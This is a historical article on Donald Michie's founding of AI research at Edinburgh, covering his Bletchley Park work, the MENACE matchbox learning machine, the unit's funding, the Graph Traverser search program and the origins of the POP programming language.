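# Donald Michie's Experimental Programming Unit and the founding of artificial intelligence research at Edinburgh

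## How did a wartime codebreaker and geneticist come to build a learning machine?

The Experimental Programming Unit was a small research group at the University of Edinburgh that worked from 1963 on making computers solve problems and learn. Donald Michie, who had broken German ciphers as a teenager and then become a geneticist, started it in a flat at 4 Hope Park Square. According to the University of Edinburgh, he was Reader in Surgical Science at the time. The university recognised the unit in January 1965, and in October 1966 it became part of a new Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception. "Machine intelligence" was Michie's usual name for artificial intelligence, the attempt to make computers do things that need thought in people. The Computer Conservation Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2002), a seminar programme, describes Michie's Edinburgh group as the first AI laboratory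 in the UK. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Donald Michie* credits him more than any other scientist with establishing mainstream AI in the country.

A post in a surgery department is an odd place to start from. The connection with computers goes back to the war.

### Codebreaking at Bletchley Park

Michie won a classics scholarship to Balliol College, Oxford, in 1942. By his own later account, he went to Bedford to enrol on a Japanese course for intelligence officers, found on arrival that he had been misinformed, and took a cryptography course instead. About six weeks later he was at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. The IEEE Computer Society's *Donald Michie* dates his service there from 1942, while other accounts say he arrived in early 1943. He had no technical training. In a discussion among computing pioneers (Computer History Museum, 2017), the historian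 Brian Randell named Michie among the first people to join the section where the machines were, and added that he was not a mathematician then.

The target was "Tunny", Bletchley's name for the cipher machine that protected teleprinter messages between the German High Command and its army groups. Copeland explains in *Colossus* how it worked. A teleprinter sends each letter as a pattern of five pulses or gaps. The machine's twelve wheels produced a second stream of letters, called the key, and the machine added one key letter to each letter of the message, pulse by pulse. Two of the same kind made a gap, and two different ones made a pulse. Adding the same key letter again restores the original (M plus N gives T, and T plus N gives M), so a receiving machine whose wheels started from the same position deciphered the message automatically. To read the traffic, the codebreakers had to know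 the patterns on the wheels and their starting positions.

Two sections at Bletchley shared this work. Major Ralph Tester's section used pencil and paper. It read nearly every message from July to October 1942, because German operators were giving away the starting positions at the head of each message. After they stopped, Tester's codebreakers depended on operators using the same settings for two messages, which was happening less and less often.

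In November 1942 the mathematician William Tutte found a statistical method for attacking the cipher. Five of the wheels moved on with every letter, but another five sometimes stood still, which left a faint regularity in the cipher. When a codebreaker tried the right starting position for the first pair of regular wheels, two streams of pulses would agree about 55% of the time, slightly more often than by chance. Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician, once estimated that the counting for a single long message might take several hundred years by hand. He proposed using electronic counters, and in 1943 became head of a new section that ran the machines. The first prototype began work in June 1943. Colossus, a large electronic computer designed by Thomas Flowers of the Post Office, followed it, and by April 1945 ten of these computers were running round the clock. The machines found the settings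 of the regular wheels, and Tester's section did the rest by hand.

Michie began under Tester and then moved to Newman's section, where he and the mathematician I. J. (Jack) Good belonged to the original staff. The IEEE Computer Society's biography says the two made a radical difference to what the new machines could do, but gives no details. The Daily Telegraph's obituary, which favorov reposted in *RIP*, says Michie's greatest contribution was to simplify the running of Colossus, so that members of the Women's Royal Naval Service could operate it without stopping it and without a mathematician at the controls. The same passage says Turing and others put Colossus together, which Copeland's history contradicts, so the claim about Michie needs some caution. Michie and Good certainly knew the whole operation well. After the war, they and other members of the section wrote the official account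 of it, *General Report on Tunny* (Michie and Good, online edition 2001), which the government kept secret until 2000.

Muggleton, in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, sees a close likeness between this work and machine learning. Codebreakers guessed at the machine settings behind a set of messages, much as a learning program tries out models that would account for a set of observations. The order of Colossus's search was also set by Bayesian reasoning, which adjusts the odds on each guess as evidence comes in. Muggleton was Michie's doctoral student and wrote with decades of hindsight, but his comparison fairly describes what Michie had in front of him at twenty, a machine that used counting to do work that had seemed to need a clever person.

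### The talks with Turing

Alan Turing, who had worked out the mathematical theory of a universal computing machine before the war, was also at Bletchley. He and Michie became friends and met weekly to play chess and discuss whether a machine could play it. In *Donald Michie*, Andresen (2001) describes Turing, Michie and Good walking in the countryside in 1943 and arguing about thinking machines. According to Andresen, all three believed that the only credible way to make a machine think was to build one that learned. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, whom Muggleton quotes, gives a similar account, in which the discussions began with chess, brought in probability and the weight of evidence, and led to Turing's fascination with a machine that could learn. Good later wrote a 1965 essay on an "ultraintelligent machine", one that could outdo any person at every intellectual task and so could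 design machines better than itself.

Most of this rests on what Michie recalled late in life. The talk he prepared for the 2002 seminar looked back sixty years, and his memory for dates was not good. In *AI in the UK* (Wheeler and Michie, 2001), he put the founding of the Experimental Programming Unit in the mid-1950s, nearly a decade too early, though he warned that he was giving a "top-of-the-head list". Some of his stories were in print earlier. Turing had turned his savings into silver and buried it for fear of a German invasion, and after the war Michie helped him look for it, without success. Michie wrote to *Computer Weekly* about the buried silver in 1977.

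The substance of the talks is better supported than their dates, because Turing published the same ideas. In his 1950 paper in *Mind*, he proposed writing a program to imitate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one to imitate an adult's. Rewards and punishments would be only part of the teaching, since Turing thought a pupil taught by them alone could receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. He wanted the machine to take instructions in a symbolic language as well. Michie recalled that Turing was preoccupied with learning machines, and the paper confirms that interest. It is harder to tell how much of this Turing had worked out by 1943, and how much Michie read back into their conversations after seeing the 1950 paper.

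### Mice and Marx

After the war, Michie returned to Oxford instead of going into computing. He took a degree in human anatomy and physiology and completed a doctorate in mammalian genetics in 1953. From 1952 to 1958 he held a research post at the University of London. In those years he and the biologist Anne McLaren, then his wife, did pioneering experiments transferring mouse embryos from one mother to another. He moved to Edinburgh in 1958 as a senior lecturer in surgical science and became a reader in 1962.

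*Mice, Marx, and the Machine*, a paper for a history of science conference in Edinburgh in July 2026, argues that both Michie's biology and his Marxist politics shaped his work in AI. Michie and McLaren were communists. According to the paper, Soviet biology influenced what they chose to study, particularly the school of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected mainstream genetics and held that organisms could pass on changes caused by their surroundings. The paper also connects Michie's politics with his later interest in AI's practical uses and social effects. Its evidence is to come from his publications and from letters that historians have hardly used. The conference programme prints only an abstract, which includes none of the letters, so the argument is still a proposal.

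In his own account of his learning machine, Michie took its central idea from experimental psychology and appealed to observations of animals learning by trial and error. He mentioned neither genes nor politics. Still, embryo transfer allows an experimenter to separate what a mouse inherits from the effects of the womb, and someone who had spent years on that problem might well take to the idea of a machine that changes with experience. The biology may have mattered more in a general way, by giving him the habit of settling questions about learning with experiments.

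### The matchbox machine

Michie had no computer of his own around 1960, and according to Scroll.in he also had a bet to win. He built his learning machine out of matchboxes and coloured beads. It played noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), always moving first. He called it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, and described it in the article "Trial and Error" in 1961, then more precisely in *The Computer Journal* in 1963.

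*Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) treats a game as a chain of choices that ends in a win, a draw or a loss. A player who learns by reinforcement should become more likely to repeat choices that led to a good result and less likely to repeat those that led to a bad one. Michie added that later choices in a game are probably more responsible for the result, so the result should count more strongly for or against them.

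The machine had one box for every position in which it might have to choose a move, with a drawing of the position on the front. Rotations and reflections of the same position shared a box. Each box contained beads of several colours, and each colour stood for an empty square. Symmetry also reduced the number of colours. The board has nine squares but only three different opening moves, to a corner, the middle of a side or the centre, so the opening box held three colours. When the centre and the middle of one side are taken, seven squares are free but only four moves are different, so that box held four colours.

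To get a move, the operator found the box for the current position, shook it and tilted it forward. The beads ran to the front, where a V-shaped partition caught the first to arrive, and the colour of that bead gave the move. After the human opponent replied, the operator did the same with the box for the new position, and they continued until the game ended. The operator then trained MENACE by changing the beads in each box used in that game. If MENACE had lost, the operator removed the chosen bead from each box. If it had drawn, the operator added one extra bead of the chosen colour to each, and if it had won, three. Michie counted a draw as a good result because noughts and crosses is a draw when both sides play well.

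He made late moves more sensitive to wins and losses by putting fewer beads in their boxes. The opening box held four beads of each colour, the boxes for MENACE's second move held three, those for its third held two and those for its fourth held one. Suppose the opening box offers three moves, so that it holds twelve beads and each move has a 4/12 chance, or about 33%. If the machine plays one of these moves and wins, seven of the fifteen beads are now that colour, and the move's chance rises to 7/15, or about 47%. If it loses, three of the remaining eleven are that colour, and the chance falls to 3/11, or about 27%. The same results have a far larger effect in a box for the fourth move, which has three free squares and one bead for each.

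| Chance of the chosen move | Opening box | Fourth-move box |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 4/12 | 1/3 |
| After a win | 7/15 | 4/6 |
| After a draw | 5/13 | 2/4 |
| After a loss | 3/11 | 0/2 |

One defeat is enough to rule out a last move for good, while the opening survives several.

Michie's 1963 paper gives the number of boxes in MENACE as 287, but most later descriptions give 304. If finished games are left out and rotations and reflections are treated as one, there is 1 position at MENACE's first move, 12 at its second, 108 at its third and 183 at its fourth, for a total of 304. Its fifth move needs no box because only one square is left. Michie's figure is therefore 17 short. Since he gives no breakdown, it is impossible to say where the difference arose, or whether the machine he built actually had 287 boxes.

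In its first tournament, MENACE played Michie 220 times over 16 hours. After about 20 games, it was drawing consistently. Michie then switched to more unusual lines of play and won for a while, until MENACE stopped losing to those too.

That works out at more than four minutes a game. With D. J. M. Martin of the computer maker Ferranti, Michie had the machine simulated on a Pegasus 2 computer, which played both sides at about a game a second. The Edinburgh firm Bruce Peebles supplied the computing facilities, and the Royal Society gave a grant. The program stored odds instead of beads. After each game it multiplied the odds on every move played, or divided them after a loss, by a number that was larger for moves near the end. For example, a move with a 2/5 chance of being chosen has odds of 2 to 3. Doubling the odds to 4 to 3 raises the chance to 4/7.

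When both sides learned, they reached near-expert play after a few hundred games, but a learner facing an opponent that moved at random never became infallible. Michie thought the reinforcements were too strong, so that early results had too much influence on the program's play and later games never fully corrected it. Random opponents are also harder to learn from because their moves can lead to any part of the game, while an expert keeps to a small part of it.

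He then changed the program to judge each result against a running average of past results, weighted towards recent games, so that a draw would count as a success for a player that usually lost and a failure for one that usually won. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The program multiplied the odds by *M* raised to the power *V* − *μ*, where *V* is the result, *μ* is the average and *M* is the ordinary multiplier for that stage of the game. For a player that had lost every game, *μ* is −1, so a draw earns the full reward that a win earned before the change.

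MENACE gained no general grasp of the game, because each box learned separately. Learning to block two crosses in a row in one position did not help it block the same threat on a different line, where the beads in another box had yet to change. Lessons carried over only between rotations and reflections of a position, which Michie had arranged himself when he drew the positions. The machine could not look ahead. It also punished every move in a lost game, including the good ones, and needed many more games to correct the mistake. Turing's warning about rewards and punishments applies here, since 220 games could give the machine only 220 results to learn from.

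The method's main restriction, as Michie made clear, is that it works only if the positions are few enough to list one by one. Chess, the game he had discussed with Turing, has far too many. A chess program would need a way to judge positions it had not encountered before, which the unit later attempted with its problem-solving program, the Graph Traverser. It would also need a computer, which Michie still did not have when he returned from a visit to the United States in 1962.

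## How was the unit set up, and who paid for it?

MENACE, the matchbox machine, had caught the interest of the US Office of Naval Research, so in 1962 Michie went to Stanford University in California to program the machine's learning method on an IBM computer. According to James Fleck's 1982 history of the field, *Development and Establishment in Artificial Intelligence*, Michie came home struck by the contrast between American and British computing facilities and began to lobby, partly by writing newspaper articles.

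He had a fair complaint, because even Edinburgh's computing staff had no computer. *Code, Cognition and Edinburgh*, an online history of AI at the university, dates the study of computer science there from 1963, when Sidney Michaelson became director of a new Computer Unit that at first had no hardware of its own. The shortage was national. A government committee under the Manchester physicist Brian Flowers finished a report on university computing in the summer of 1965. According to Swansea University's *The Computer Revolution and Us*, the committee still had to recommend decent facilities at each university.

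### The flat at Hope Park Square

In 1963 Michie moved from his rooms in surgical science into the flat, with a secretary and some part-time helpers, but he apparently kept his post. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, describes him as still a reader in surgical science, and the British Library's *Biology in machine intelligence* describes the group as a special project under the Edinburgh Medical School. If both are right, the medical school was probably the first backer of AI research at Edinburgh, since it would have gone on paying Michie's salary as a reader while he worked on something else.

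Michaelson's Computer Unit, a separate venture, began in the same year. It took research students from 1963, started a postgraduate diploma in 1964 and was teaching undergraduates by 1965. In 1966 it split into a Department of Computer Science, under Michaelson, and the Edinburgh Regional Computing Centre, under Gordon "Tommy" Thomas. Michie's group and its successors, according to Howe's history, taught only postgraduates until 1974. This freed them for research but left them without undergraduate classes to justify their cost to the rest of the university. Fleck later gave the emphasis on research over teaching as one reason why other departments, which had heavy teaching loads, came to resent AI at Edinburgh.

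Michie had a flat, a secretary and some part-time help, but he needed outside money to pay for researchers and computer time.

### The survey of British computing

Michie approached C. Jolliffe, an official at the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research (DSIR), the government body that then funded civil research, and was commissioned to survey computing research in Britain. The Science Research Council (SRC), which took over the DSIR's university grants in 1965, published the survey that year as *Computing Science in 1964*. Its subtitle described it as a pilot study of university-based research, so it did not set out to cover computer companies or government laboratories.

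Michie was a reader in surgical science, so it was unusual for him to be describing to funders what computing research consisted of. The job also put him in a strong position, because he wanted money from them for machine intelligence.

According to a note in *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), the survey included a drawing of the field as a dumbbell. One bell stood for advanced computer science and automation, and the other for research that used computers to study the central nervous system. Michie labelled the bar joining them a bridge or "channel of communication" and marked it with a question mark. He put "Machine Intelligence" in the computing bell, close to the bridge, and "Computational Psychology" close to the bridge on the other side.

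Classing machine intelligence as a branch of computer science mattered for funding, because a committee for computing could reasonably support it. This classification also left the link with brain research an open question. Michie, who had come to the field through biology and the psychology of learning, could have centred it on those subjects instead, but he would then have had to apply to different committees.

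In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for the SRC that, like Michie's drawing, divided the field into two ends and a middle. Category A was advanced automation, category C was computer-based research on the central nervous system, and category B was the bridge between them, which included building robots. Lighthill approved of the two ends and thought little of the middle. Agar finds the two divisions so alike that Lighthill "must have, directly or indirectly" based his on Michie's, and calls this a remarkable irony.

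Lighthill could have seen the drawing, since the SRC had published the survey and commissioned his report, and he wrote to Michie in February 1972 while preparing it. Still, the division between engineering and the study of the brain was not unique to Michie, and the two men could have arrived at it separately. The wording is the strongest evidence for borrowing, but it calls for some caution because Agar's note cites both the survey and a commentary on Lighthill's report that Michie wrote in August 1972. If Agar took the description from the commentary, Michie may have relabelled his old drawing to bring out the likeness.

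The two maps also place Michie's work differently, and this difference hurt him most. Michie put machine intelligence inside the computing bell, where it would survive even if the bridge failed. Lighthill put robots on the bridge, and by 1972 robots were the main work of Michie's group.

### DSIR money and SRC money

The Science Research Council did not begin work until April 1965, more than two years after Michie's visit to America, so any government research grant that the unit received in 1963 or 1964 must have come from the DSIR. Popular accounts of the founding tend to leave out this gap and describe Michie returning from America and persuading the new council to back him.

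According to the programme for the Computer Conservation Society's 2002 seminar, Jim Doran worked in the unit as a junior research fellow from 1964, before the university had recognised it and before the Science Research Council existed. His salary could have come from a Department of Scientific and Industrial Research grant or from the university, but the programme doesn't give the source.

The amounts are even harder to establish. Howe gives no size, date or purpose for any grant to the unit before it became part of a department. Neither does *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024), whose first mention of outside money is a "large" SRC grant for the new department. The Royal Society grant helped to pay for simulating MENACE, but it supported the matchbox work and not the unit. These accounts therefore don't show how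 much the DSIR spent on Michie's group, or how much the SRC added in its first year and a half.

After the SRC's arrival, Michie would be judged by a new computing board under Lord Halsbury. Halsbury had earlier run the National Research Development Corporation, the state body that helped finance Britain's first commercial computers, so he was at least likely to take an expensive request for computing seriously.

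### 1963 or 1965?

The University of Edinburgh's *History of AI at Edinburgh* dates the Experimental Programming Unit from 1963 to 1966. Howe and Williams, in *A Short History of the Antecedents of the School of Informatics*, both say that a research group started in 1963 and became the unit in 1965.

These dates mark different events. In 1963 Michie had a group and an address, and in January 1965 the university made the group an official body and gave him the title of director. It is unclear when people began to use the name. The British Library's account and the 2002 seminar programme both apply it to the years before 1965, but both were written decades later and may reflect the name people remembered. The two-step version has less support than the number of histories repeating it suggests, because Williams and colleagues state that they based their chronology heavily on Howe. Howe did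 have first-hand knowledge, having worked with Michie in the 1960s and later run the Department of Artificial Intelligence for almost twenty years.

Michie seems to have thought of 1965 as the real beginning. His talk for the 2002 seminar was to run from 1942 to 1965, when, in the programme's words, the laboratory was "truly launched". In the list he gave Wheeler and Michie's article the year before, he also dated two other things to 1965: the first of his Machine Intelligence workshops and a postgraduate Diploma in Machine Intelligence, which he called the world's first graduate course in AI. The list is a poor guide to dates, since it has Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins arriving from Cambridge in 1968 to set up a department that had existed since 1966. But the diploma does suggest an official unit, since a private project in a flat could hardly have awarded one.

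Michael Swann, the dean of science, supported Michie's group in the years before 1966. As a zoologist, he could judge Michie's record in embryo research for himself. His support mattered because Michie belonged to the medical school, which had little reason to keep a computing project for long. The Faculty of Science was a more natural home, and Bernard Meltzer, an Edinburgh colleague, set up his Metamathematics Unit there in the mid-1960s to work on automated reasoning. Neither Howe nor Williams and colleagues mention Swann's help, so it is hard to say whether he found money for the unit, argued for its recognition, or just made his approval known. Swann became the university's principal later in 1965, which must have made his support more valuable.

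Swann may later have become less supportive of Michie. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that Swann shared the view that AI at Edinburgh had done well after Michie "moved to the sidelines". But Lighthill was defending his own report, and his letter is not evidence of what Swann thought in 1965.

### Did the survey win the money?

Fleck thinks the survey "undoubtedly" led to generous funding for Michie's work, and the sequence of events makes this plausible. Michie asked the DSIR for support, and it commissioned the survey from him. The SRC published it, and within about a year was paying for a department built partly around him. Writing the survey also gave Michie a reason to deal with the officials who handled grants, and showed him what other universities were doing and what they lacked.

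But the order of events does not prove that one caused the next. The university recognised the unit in January 1965, before the SRC existed to publish the survey, although people may have read a draft or heard from Michie what it would contain. Michie was a geneticist with a secretary and a flat when officials asked him to carry out a national survey, so they presumably thought well of him already. That good opinion could have led to both the commission and the later grants, in which case the survey was more a sign of Michie's standing than the source of it.

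The large grant of 1966 is also weak evidence of the survey's influence, because Michie shared it with Gregory and Longuet-Higgins, who brought reputations of their own and a plan for a brain research institute. The SRC might have funded those two generously whatever Michie had written about computing.

Funding for university computing was growing, and Edinburgh would have benefited even if Michie had stayed in surgery. The Flowers committee recommended advanced regional centres in London, Manchester and Edinburgh, and its report went to Parliament in January 1966. Its members came from physics and were concerned with getting computers into universities rather than with research on learning programs. Flowers later headed the SRC, where he commissioned Lighthill's report.

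Michie's interest in the outcome is a reason to read the survey carefully, but it does not make its findings wrong. In 1964 almost anyone in Britain who knew enough about machine intelligence to describe it would also have wanted money for it. The conflict of interest matters more when judging whether the survey led to the funding, because that story is flattering both to its author and to the funders, who appear to have acted on evidence. Michie's grant applications and the minutes of the committees that read them would be a better test. If the referees cited the survey, Fleck is right. Without that evidence, the survey probably helped, but "undoubtedly" is too strong.

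## Who worked in the unit, and what did they try to make computers do?

Michie's survey of British interest in non-numerical computing seems to have brought him a recruit, Robin Popplestone. In the spring of 1965, Michie gave a talk at Leeds University, where Popplestone was an assistant lecturer in mathematics and, by his own account, not a great success. Popplestone recalls in *The Early Development of POP*, a memoir from about 1994, that Michie was conducting the survey at the time and invited him to speak at Edinburgh. Popplestone arrived a week early, but everyone was hospitable, and he soon had a job there.

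The people he met on that visit included Rod Burstall, Jim Doran, Margaret Pithie, Jean Hayes and Roger Chambers. Burstall had studied physics at Cambridge and then operational research, the mathematics of running organisations efficiently, at Birmingham. Fleck calls him Michie's second in command. This fits Popplestone's story, in which Burstall first suggested hiring him and apparently talked Michie into it. Doran had studied mathematics at Oxford, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Jim Doran*, and was a junior research fellow from 1964 to 1969, with the SRC funding his fellowship by early 1966. Hayes studied how people solve puzzles, and John Collins helped Michie plan a computer system for the unit.

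The Computer Conservation Society advertised Doran's 2002 talk as offering some insight into the "adventurous and combative atmosphere" of the early days. Popplestone remembered the evenings as one long party and felt that he had finally made it into the sixties. He had set off for his new job by sea, in a catamaran he had built. It broke both its daggerboards in the North Sea, a trawler rescued him, and the boat was destroyed when the crew tried to lift it. He spent years denying that a nearly complete doctoral thesis had been lost with it.

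### What the unit was trying to do

The unit's main project was a program that could solve many kinds of problem. In *Experiments with the Graph Traverser program*, Doran and Michie (1966) explain that earlier researchers had tended to concentrate either on judging positions or on choosing operations. A chess program judges positions when it scores the boards it might reach. Choosing operations involved setting intermediate goals and asking which operation would help with each. Doran and Michie wanted "to bind these two basic procedures into a unified framework". Their first version only judged positions, and they planned to add learning next.

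Programs of this kind use heuristic search, which means trying the most promising steps first, as judged by a rule of thumb that can be wrong. This can take less computation than an exact method. Burstall, for example, had written a heuristic program to design electricity supply networks. The existing exact method required calculations that grew exponentially with the size of the network and became impractical beyond nine or ten stations. Burstall's program handled 16 stations, and although its designs were not always the best possible, they compared well with those of experienced engineers.

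"Experimental programming" fairly describes how the group worked. A researcher might suspect, for instance, that keeping the pieces of a puzzle in the right order matters more than getting each piece near its proper place. This idea about thinking can stay vague in conversation, but to put it into a program, the researcher has to specify exactly how much order counts. The researcher can then run the program on a fixed set of puzzles, measure the results, change the rule and run it again. Michie had worked in much the same way with mice and matchboxes.

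### How the Graph Traverser worked

The Graph Traverser treated a problem as a graph, a set of points joined by links. Each point was a state of the problem, such as an arrangement of tiles, and each link was a legal move. Solving the problem meant finding a path from the starting state to the goal.

The user had to supply two procedures. One, called "develop", listed every state that could be reached from a given state in a single move. The other, the evaluation function, gave each state a number meant to rise with its distance from the goal, so lower numbers were better. The rest of the program stayed the same from one problem to the next. Unlike MENACE's boxes, an evaluation function can handle positions that are new to the program.

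The program began with only the starting state in memory. It repeatedly chose the undeveloped state with the lowest score, developed it, and stored any new states with their scores and a note of the state each came from. If two states tied, it chose the one it had found earlier. When it reached the goal, it followed the notes backwards to recover the path.

Doran and Michie's first test was the eight-puzzle, which has eight numbered tiles and one empty space in a three-by-three frame. Here is a very easy case:

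```
Start      Goal
8 1 3      1 2 3
. 2 4      8 . 4
7 6 5      7 6 5
```

Suppose the score is the total number of squares the tiles are from home. Tiles 8, 1 and 2 are each one square away, so the start scores 3. Of the three possible moves, sliding the 8 down gives a score of 2, while sliding the 7 up or the 2 left gives 4. The program stores all three positions and develops the one that scores 2. From there, sliding the 1 left gives a score of 1, and sliding the 8 back up returns to the start, which the program already has. It develops the position that scores 1, slides the 2 up, and reaches the goal.

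The two positions that scored 4 remain in memory. If every new position on the good line had scored 5 or more, the program would have returned to one of them, however far away it was. It could therefore recover from a mistaken judgement without retracing its moves one at a time.

The program could hold only a preset number of states, 500 in some of the tests. When it reached the limit, it picked the most promising undeveloped state, printed the path to it, erased everything else and started a new search from there. If that choice was poor, the program could no longer go back to the alternatives. In the first *Machine Intelligence* volume, Doran soon described a version that committed to one move at a time and erased only the part of the search which that move had made useless.

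The score also left out the number of moves already made, so the program could find a roundabout path. In 1968 Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published the method now called A*, which adds the cost of the path so far to the estimated cost of the rest. A* finds the shortest path as long as the estimate is never too high. The Graph Traverser was guaranteed to do so only when every state had the same score. It then searched every state one move from the start, then every state two moves away, and so on, which is very slow.

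### Measuring a search

The eight-puzzle made a good test because another researcher, P. D. A. Schofield, had already analysed it completely. Schofield's program worked outwards from the goal through all 20,160 soluble positions with the centre empty. Doran and Michie therefore knew the shortest solution for each starting position, and knew that the hardest took 30 moves.

Their evaluation function had two parts. The position count, *P*, was the total distance of the tiles from home, as in the example above. The sequence count, *S*, came from going round the outer squares and adding 2 for each tile that did not have its proper successor next to it, with a separate rule for a tile in the centre. The full score was *P* + *wS*, where *w* set how much the order of the tiles counted. These two positions show the difference it makes:

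```
 A          B
7 8 1      2 1 3
6 . 2      8 . 4
5 4 3      7 5 6
```

In A every tile is two squares from its goal position, but the tiles are in the right order, so *P* is 16 and *S* is 0. In B four tiles are out of place by one square each, but six tiles have the wrong successor, so *P* is 4 and *S* is 12. If *w* is 0, B looks much closer to the goal. If *w* is 1, they tie at 16, and if it is higher, A looks closer.

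To compare such settings, Doran and Michie used a measure they called penetrance, the length of the path found divided by the number of states developed. It is 100% when the search goes directly to the goal and falls as the program develops more states that are not on the path. They also used path efficiency, the shortest possible length divided by the length found. Multiplying the two gives development efficiency, the fewest states that could have been enough divided by the number developed. If the shortest path is 20 moves and the program finds one of 25 after developing 50 states, path efficiency is 80%, penetrance is 50% and development efficiency is 40%.

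They tested the program on twelve starting positions 30 moves from the goal, and on a second set at varying distances. The averages for the second set exclude its two easiest positions.

| Average result | Position only (*w* = 0) | Order weighted heavily (*w* = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve hardest: path efficiency | 52.7% | 72.0% |
| Twelve hardest: penetrance | 20.8% | 63.3% |
| Twelve hardest: development efficiency | 10.9% | 46.7% |
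| Seven mixed: path efficiency | 41.2% | 75.5% |
| Seven mixed: penetrance | 12.0% | 72.7% |
| Seven mixed: development efficiency | 5.3% | 58.4% |

Counting order improved the program on every measure, and raising *w* above 9 changed nothing. Doran and Michie had half expected that a search that needed less computation would find a longer path, but they saw no sign of this. The sample is small, though, and the puzzle's right answer was already known.

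They cared most about penetrance because measuring it does not require knowing the shortest path, which nobody knows in advance in a real problem. A program can also calculate its penetrance partway through a search, and could in principle use the result to adjust its own evaluation function.

### Harder puzzles and some algebra

The fifteen-puzzle, with fifteen tiles in a four-by-four frame, showed how much depended on the evaluation function. When the score counted only position, the program tended to leave one tile far from home, blocked by tiles that were nearly in place. In one case tile 3 was five moves from home and every other tile was within two. To correct this, Doran and Michie raised each distance to a power, so that one large error counted for more than several small ones. With a power of 2, a tile five squares away adds 25 to the score, while five tiles each one square away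 add only 5 in total. They also gave extra weight to tiles far from the empty space.

This exposed a second fault. The program would reach positions that looked almost finished but had two neighbouring tiles reversed, and it could correct them only by undoing much of what it had done. They added a penalty for each reversal, which they admitted was an ad hoc fix. They then tried 27 combinations of weights on ten starting positions. The best solved six before the memory filled, and some solved none.

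They got better results when they went back to the eight-puzzle and used this function there. On the twelve hardest positions its average penetrance was 73%, against 63% for the function they had designed for that puzzle. On the mixed set it did worse, with 65% against 73%.

The program failed more sharply on the Passalong, a sliding-block puzzle that psychologists used as a mental test. On the seventh problem in the series, it found a shortest solution of 30 moves after developing only 32 states, a penetrance of 94%. On the eighth, it again found a path of 30 moves, two more than necessary, but developed 156 states, and penetrance fell to 19%. Penetrance stayed near 20% for the next two problems. The paths were still fairly short, but the evaluation function no longer guided the search much.

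To show that the program could do more than solve puzzles, they gave it an algebra exercise. It had to turn (h(af))((cd)c) into ((((ac)c)d)f)h by swapping the two sides of a product or moving brackets, one step at a time. The two expressions must be equal under these rules because they contain the same letters, but the program had to find the steps. Its shortest solution took nine steps, one more than the best anyone had found by hand. It succeeded only for a middle range of settings and ran out of memory with the others. Popplestone put the program to more serious use in his work on proving theorems in group theory.

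Doran and Michie did only a preliminary test of the idea that a program could adjust itself. They ran fifteen-puzzle searches with 11 different settings, let the memory fill once, and compared the penetrance up to that point with how well the next stage went. The two were clearly correlated, so a program could plausibly learn from penetrance, but theirs did not yet do so. Michie and R. Ross did not report on an "Adaptive Graph Traverser" until 1970, well after the unit had joined the 1966 department.

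Generality also made the program slow. It took about 20 seconds to solve a difficult eight-puzzle on an Elliott 503 computer, roughly ten times as long as a program written specially for the puzzle. Doran and Michie replied that a general program saves labour when a problem needs solving only once, and can help a programmer design a faster one. Their argument is reasonable, but a person still had to devise the evaluation function that guided the search, and for the fifteen-puzzle this took most of the effort.

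Doran and Michie also pointed out that, because tile moves are reversible, the program could have saved effort by searching from the start and the goal at once until the two searches met. They compared searching to filling a sphere in a space of *n* dimensions. Two spheres of half the radius have a combined volume smaller by a factor of 2 to the power *n* − 1, so in ten dimensions searching from both ends would cut the work by a factor of 512.

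### The same puzzles for people

The unit studied human problem solving alongside its work on the program. Hayes, Michie, K. E. Pole and Schofield gave five eight-puzzle positions to three groups of about a dozen people. Those who had never seen the puzzle reached average path efficiencies of 30% to 40%, and the best of them passed 70% with practice. Doran, Michie and others who knew the puzzle well reached 70% to 90%.

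The program's 72% to 76% therefore put it level with practised people. Doran and Michie did not think this very significant, because the program could remember hundreds of positions, about ten times as many as they thought a person could. The Passalong results are more suggestive, because people also found the puzzle abruptly harder at the eighth problem, where the program's penetrance collapsed. This one coincidence does not show that people and the program were searching in the same way, but the project made such comparisons possible.

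### From COWSEL to POP-2

For the Graph Traverser work, Doran and Michie borrowed computing facilities from Oxford's Unit of Biometry and Bristol University's Computer Unit. Michie's unit had meanwhile found the money for its own computer, an Elliott 4120, which Popplestone believed arrived early in 1966.

The unit's accepted language was Algol 60, which was designed mainly for numerical work. The Graph Traverser had to store every problem state as a table of whole numbers, which suits tiles but is awkward for an algebraic expression whose brackets keep moving. Popplestone preferred lists, which can grow, shrink and contain other lists. Programs that use lists keep making new ones and abandoning old ones, so they need a "garbage collector" to find the abandoned lists and free their memory. Popplestone argued that nobody could add a garbage collector to the unit's Algol, because a running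 program kept no record of which items in its memory were list addresses and which were ordinary data.

Popplestone had already written a language at Leeds and Bradford called COWSEL, for "Controlled Working Space Language". Its instructions put the data before the operation. For example, "y hd x equal" took the first item, or head, of the list y, then took x, and tested whether they were the same. He describes putting COWSEL on the new computer as "a little rebellion", done partly in secret. He let users type instructions at the machine's console as well as feed them in on paper tape, so they could try something and see the result at once.

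Burstall liked Popplestone's language, COWSEL, and arranged a demonstration, where Popplestone wrote a small procedure on the spot at Michie's request. Michie liked everything except the name, which he thought was boring and had nothing to do with cows. Popplestone resisted changing it, but returned from a short holiday to find the language renamed POP, for "Package for Online Programming". The unit's numbered reports support this part of Popplestone's memoir. One dated 21 April 1966 still uses the name COWSEL, and a later one uses POP-1. Burstall then added a way to write expressions in ordinary notation, such as f(g(1,2)).

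By July 1966 Burstall and Popplestone had decided to redesign the language from scratch, with Burstall working on the theory and Popplestone making it run. The result, POP-2, had the arrays and decimal numbers they thought robots might need, and let users define their own kinds of data. A program could also create new functions while it was running and pass them around like any other data. Michie used this style of programming for "memo functions", which keep a table of past results and look them up instead of recalculating them.

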